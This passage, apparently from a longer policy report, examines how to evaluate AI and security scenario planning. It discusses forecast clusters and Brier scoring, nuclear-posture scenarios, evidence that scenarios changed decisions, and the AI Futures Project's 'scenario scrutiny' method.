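Scoblic and Tetlock propose pairing scenarios with forecasts. For each scenario, analysts write a cluster of near-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world is heading that way. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For the Triumphant China scenario, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, on December 31, 2020, whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when Chinese state television would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

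The questions in a cluster are meant to be varied, so that one dramatic event doesn't sway the analysts too much, and to include some that could count against the scenario. If the forecasts in a cluster all start moving the same way, officials can reconsider their strategy before any of the events has happened, which is earlier than ordinary signposts would allow.

The Brier rule scores a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In Scoblic and Tetlock's illustration, forecasters' estimate of the chance that China takes the island rises from 10 to 20 percent.

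| Forecast | Score if China takes the island | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 20 percent | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

A navy would want to know that the risk had doubled, but if China leaves Taiwan alone, the forecasters who gave the warning get the worse score. If the true chance were 20 percent, a forecaster who answered 20 percent would average 0.16 over many such questions, and one who answered 10 percent would average 0.17 (lower is better). Because the difference is so small, it takes a great many questions to separate skill from luck.

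The score also measures the forecasters rather than the scenario. They could predict the island's fate perfectly even if it was a poor clue to China's position in 2050. The proposal's main weakness is that analysts have to choose the questions by judgment, and nobody can check that judgment for decades.

The questions have to be about the near term because, according to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) is more careful, noting that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead in Tetlock's study of political experts, but that the study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasts beyond three or five years are futile.

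Nelson, who co-wrote the warning about fictional scenarios, has since combined scenarios with probability estimates. In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) study an American plan to put nuclear-armed cruise missiles on submarines in the mid-2030s. They interviewed 18 experts and built four futures by varying the pace of technological change and whether others see the American nuclear posture as defensive or offensive. Experts then gave probabilities for 15 questions, such as whether China will have more than 1,000 strategic warheads by the end of 2035.

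The forecasts pointed most strongly to a future of disruptive technology and a defensive American posture. In the earlier scenario exercise, the group assigned to a future of steady technology and an offensive posture had thought its own future the most plausible. One group is weak evidence, but Montgomery and Nelson would expect this of people who had spent their time on a single story. The project could notice it by comparing the group's view with the forecasts.

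Most of the questions run to the end of 2035, so forecasters will wait nine years for most of their scores. Two are about what the participants will believe in 2035 about submarine detection and missile defense, which is easier to establish than whether those beliefs are true, but less useful. A few questions that expire in 2027 would give officials an early idea of whose probabilities to trust.

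Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held an AI workshop that turned about 20 indicators into forecasting questions on government policy and coordination between laboratories. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organizers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

### Citation and changed choice

Officials can refer to a scenario set without doing anything differently. The British government published its first AI scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, as an annex to a discussion paper. This shows that officials thought the scenarios worth circulating, but not that anyone made a different decision after reading them. A citation in a budget or a law wouldn't show that either, since the drafters might have added it to support a choice they had already made.

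To show that scenarios changed a decision, an evaluator needs evidence of what the decision-maker would have done without them. The transportation workshops came closer to providing this than most exercises because the researchers recorded each expert's advice beforehand. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) reports that the agencies and companies also planned to use the results in their long-range planning. But a change in an expert's advice does not show that a different highway was built.

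Timing also limits a scenario set's influence. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to develop the new cruise missile and provided $2 billion for it when Nelson and Kvaratskhelia published their scenarios. They sensibly recommend tying the remaining decisions, such as how many missiles to deploy, to observable developments.

Some of the more memorable examples of influence come from fiction. Montgomery and Nelson recount that President Clinton increased spending on biodefense after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise, and that President Reagan asked about the security of nuclear command systems after watching the film *WarGames*. The order of events doesn't prove that the novel caused the spending, and biodefense may have deserved the money anyway. But a story that would fail a consistency test seems to have influenced a president more than most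 official scenarios are likely to.

The ministry can collect better evidence with little effort. Before the minister reads the scenarios, the staff ask her to write down which option she prefers and what would change her mind. They ask again afterward. If she has switched from relying on suppliers to building a small facility, and cites a deadline she learned from the scenarios, the staff have good grounds to think the scenarios influenced her. If she prefers the same option but now wants the next contract to include the right to keep copies of models, that also counts as a changed choice.

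### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed "scenario scrutiny" to connect scenarios to policy more directly. Under this method, anyone who recommends a policy for advanced AI tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which that policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. The exercise tests a single plan, unlike scenario planning, which explores what might happen.

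The ministry could apply this to its hope that Washington will guarantee it access. In the story, the two governments sign the guarantee in 2028. In 2030 an American company builds a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, and American officials worry that spies will steal it through an ally. The officials have a strong reason to suspend the guarantee, and the ministry can't stop them because the model runs on American soil. The writer can keep the hoped-for ending only by giving the ministry a recent model on its own machines before the crisis. The team had reached the same answer by working backward from a cutoff, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people did both exercises.

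The AI Futures Project expects the method to expose several weaknesses. Some proposals are little more than appealing words, such as a call for "democratic" development of AGI that doesn't specify who would do what. Others stop too early, such as plans to beat China to AGI, which often omit what the United States would do with its lead.

The project also describes how scrutinizing a scenario changed its writers' own plans. They wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI surpasses the best human programmers, but realized that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story and changed their current policy priorities to match. This is a documented change in decisions, though by the writers rather than by officials.

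When a policy is tested against a scenario, the result depends on the story the writer starts from. The AI Futures Project argues that laws making developers pay for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company with a two-month lead must either trust a system it doesn't understand or let a Chinese rival overtake it. Somebody who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a story in which the same laws work well. The project accepts this and hopes the two sides will then argue about which story is more plausible. That would be better than trading slogans, but whoever writes the first story still has an advantage.

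One reader objects in a comment that the question about interests assumes governments are rational, when leaders also act out of pride or on a whim. The ministry could address this by rewriting one step so that an important leader does something foolish, then checking whether the plan still works.

The AI Futures Project admits that a detailed story can give its writer false confidence, and considers becoming too attached to one scenario perhaps the biggest risk. The transportation experiments suggest this worry is justified, because experts who worked with a single future changed their advice to fit it. The project treats a good story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a construction bid, and wants policies that would also work in many other futures. The test would be stronger if an opponent of the policy wrote one of those futures.

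The project has since published a long policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a way to delay superintelligence. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. If he attaches a date to that estimate, readers will eventually be able to score its accuracy, which they can't do with the story.
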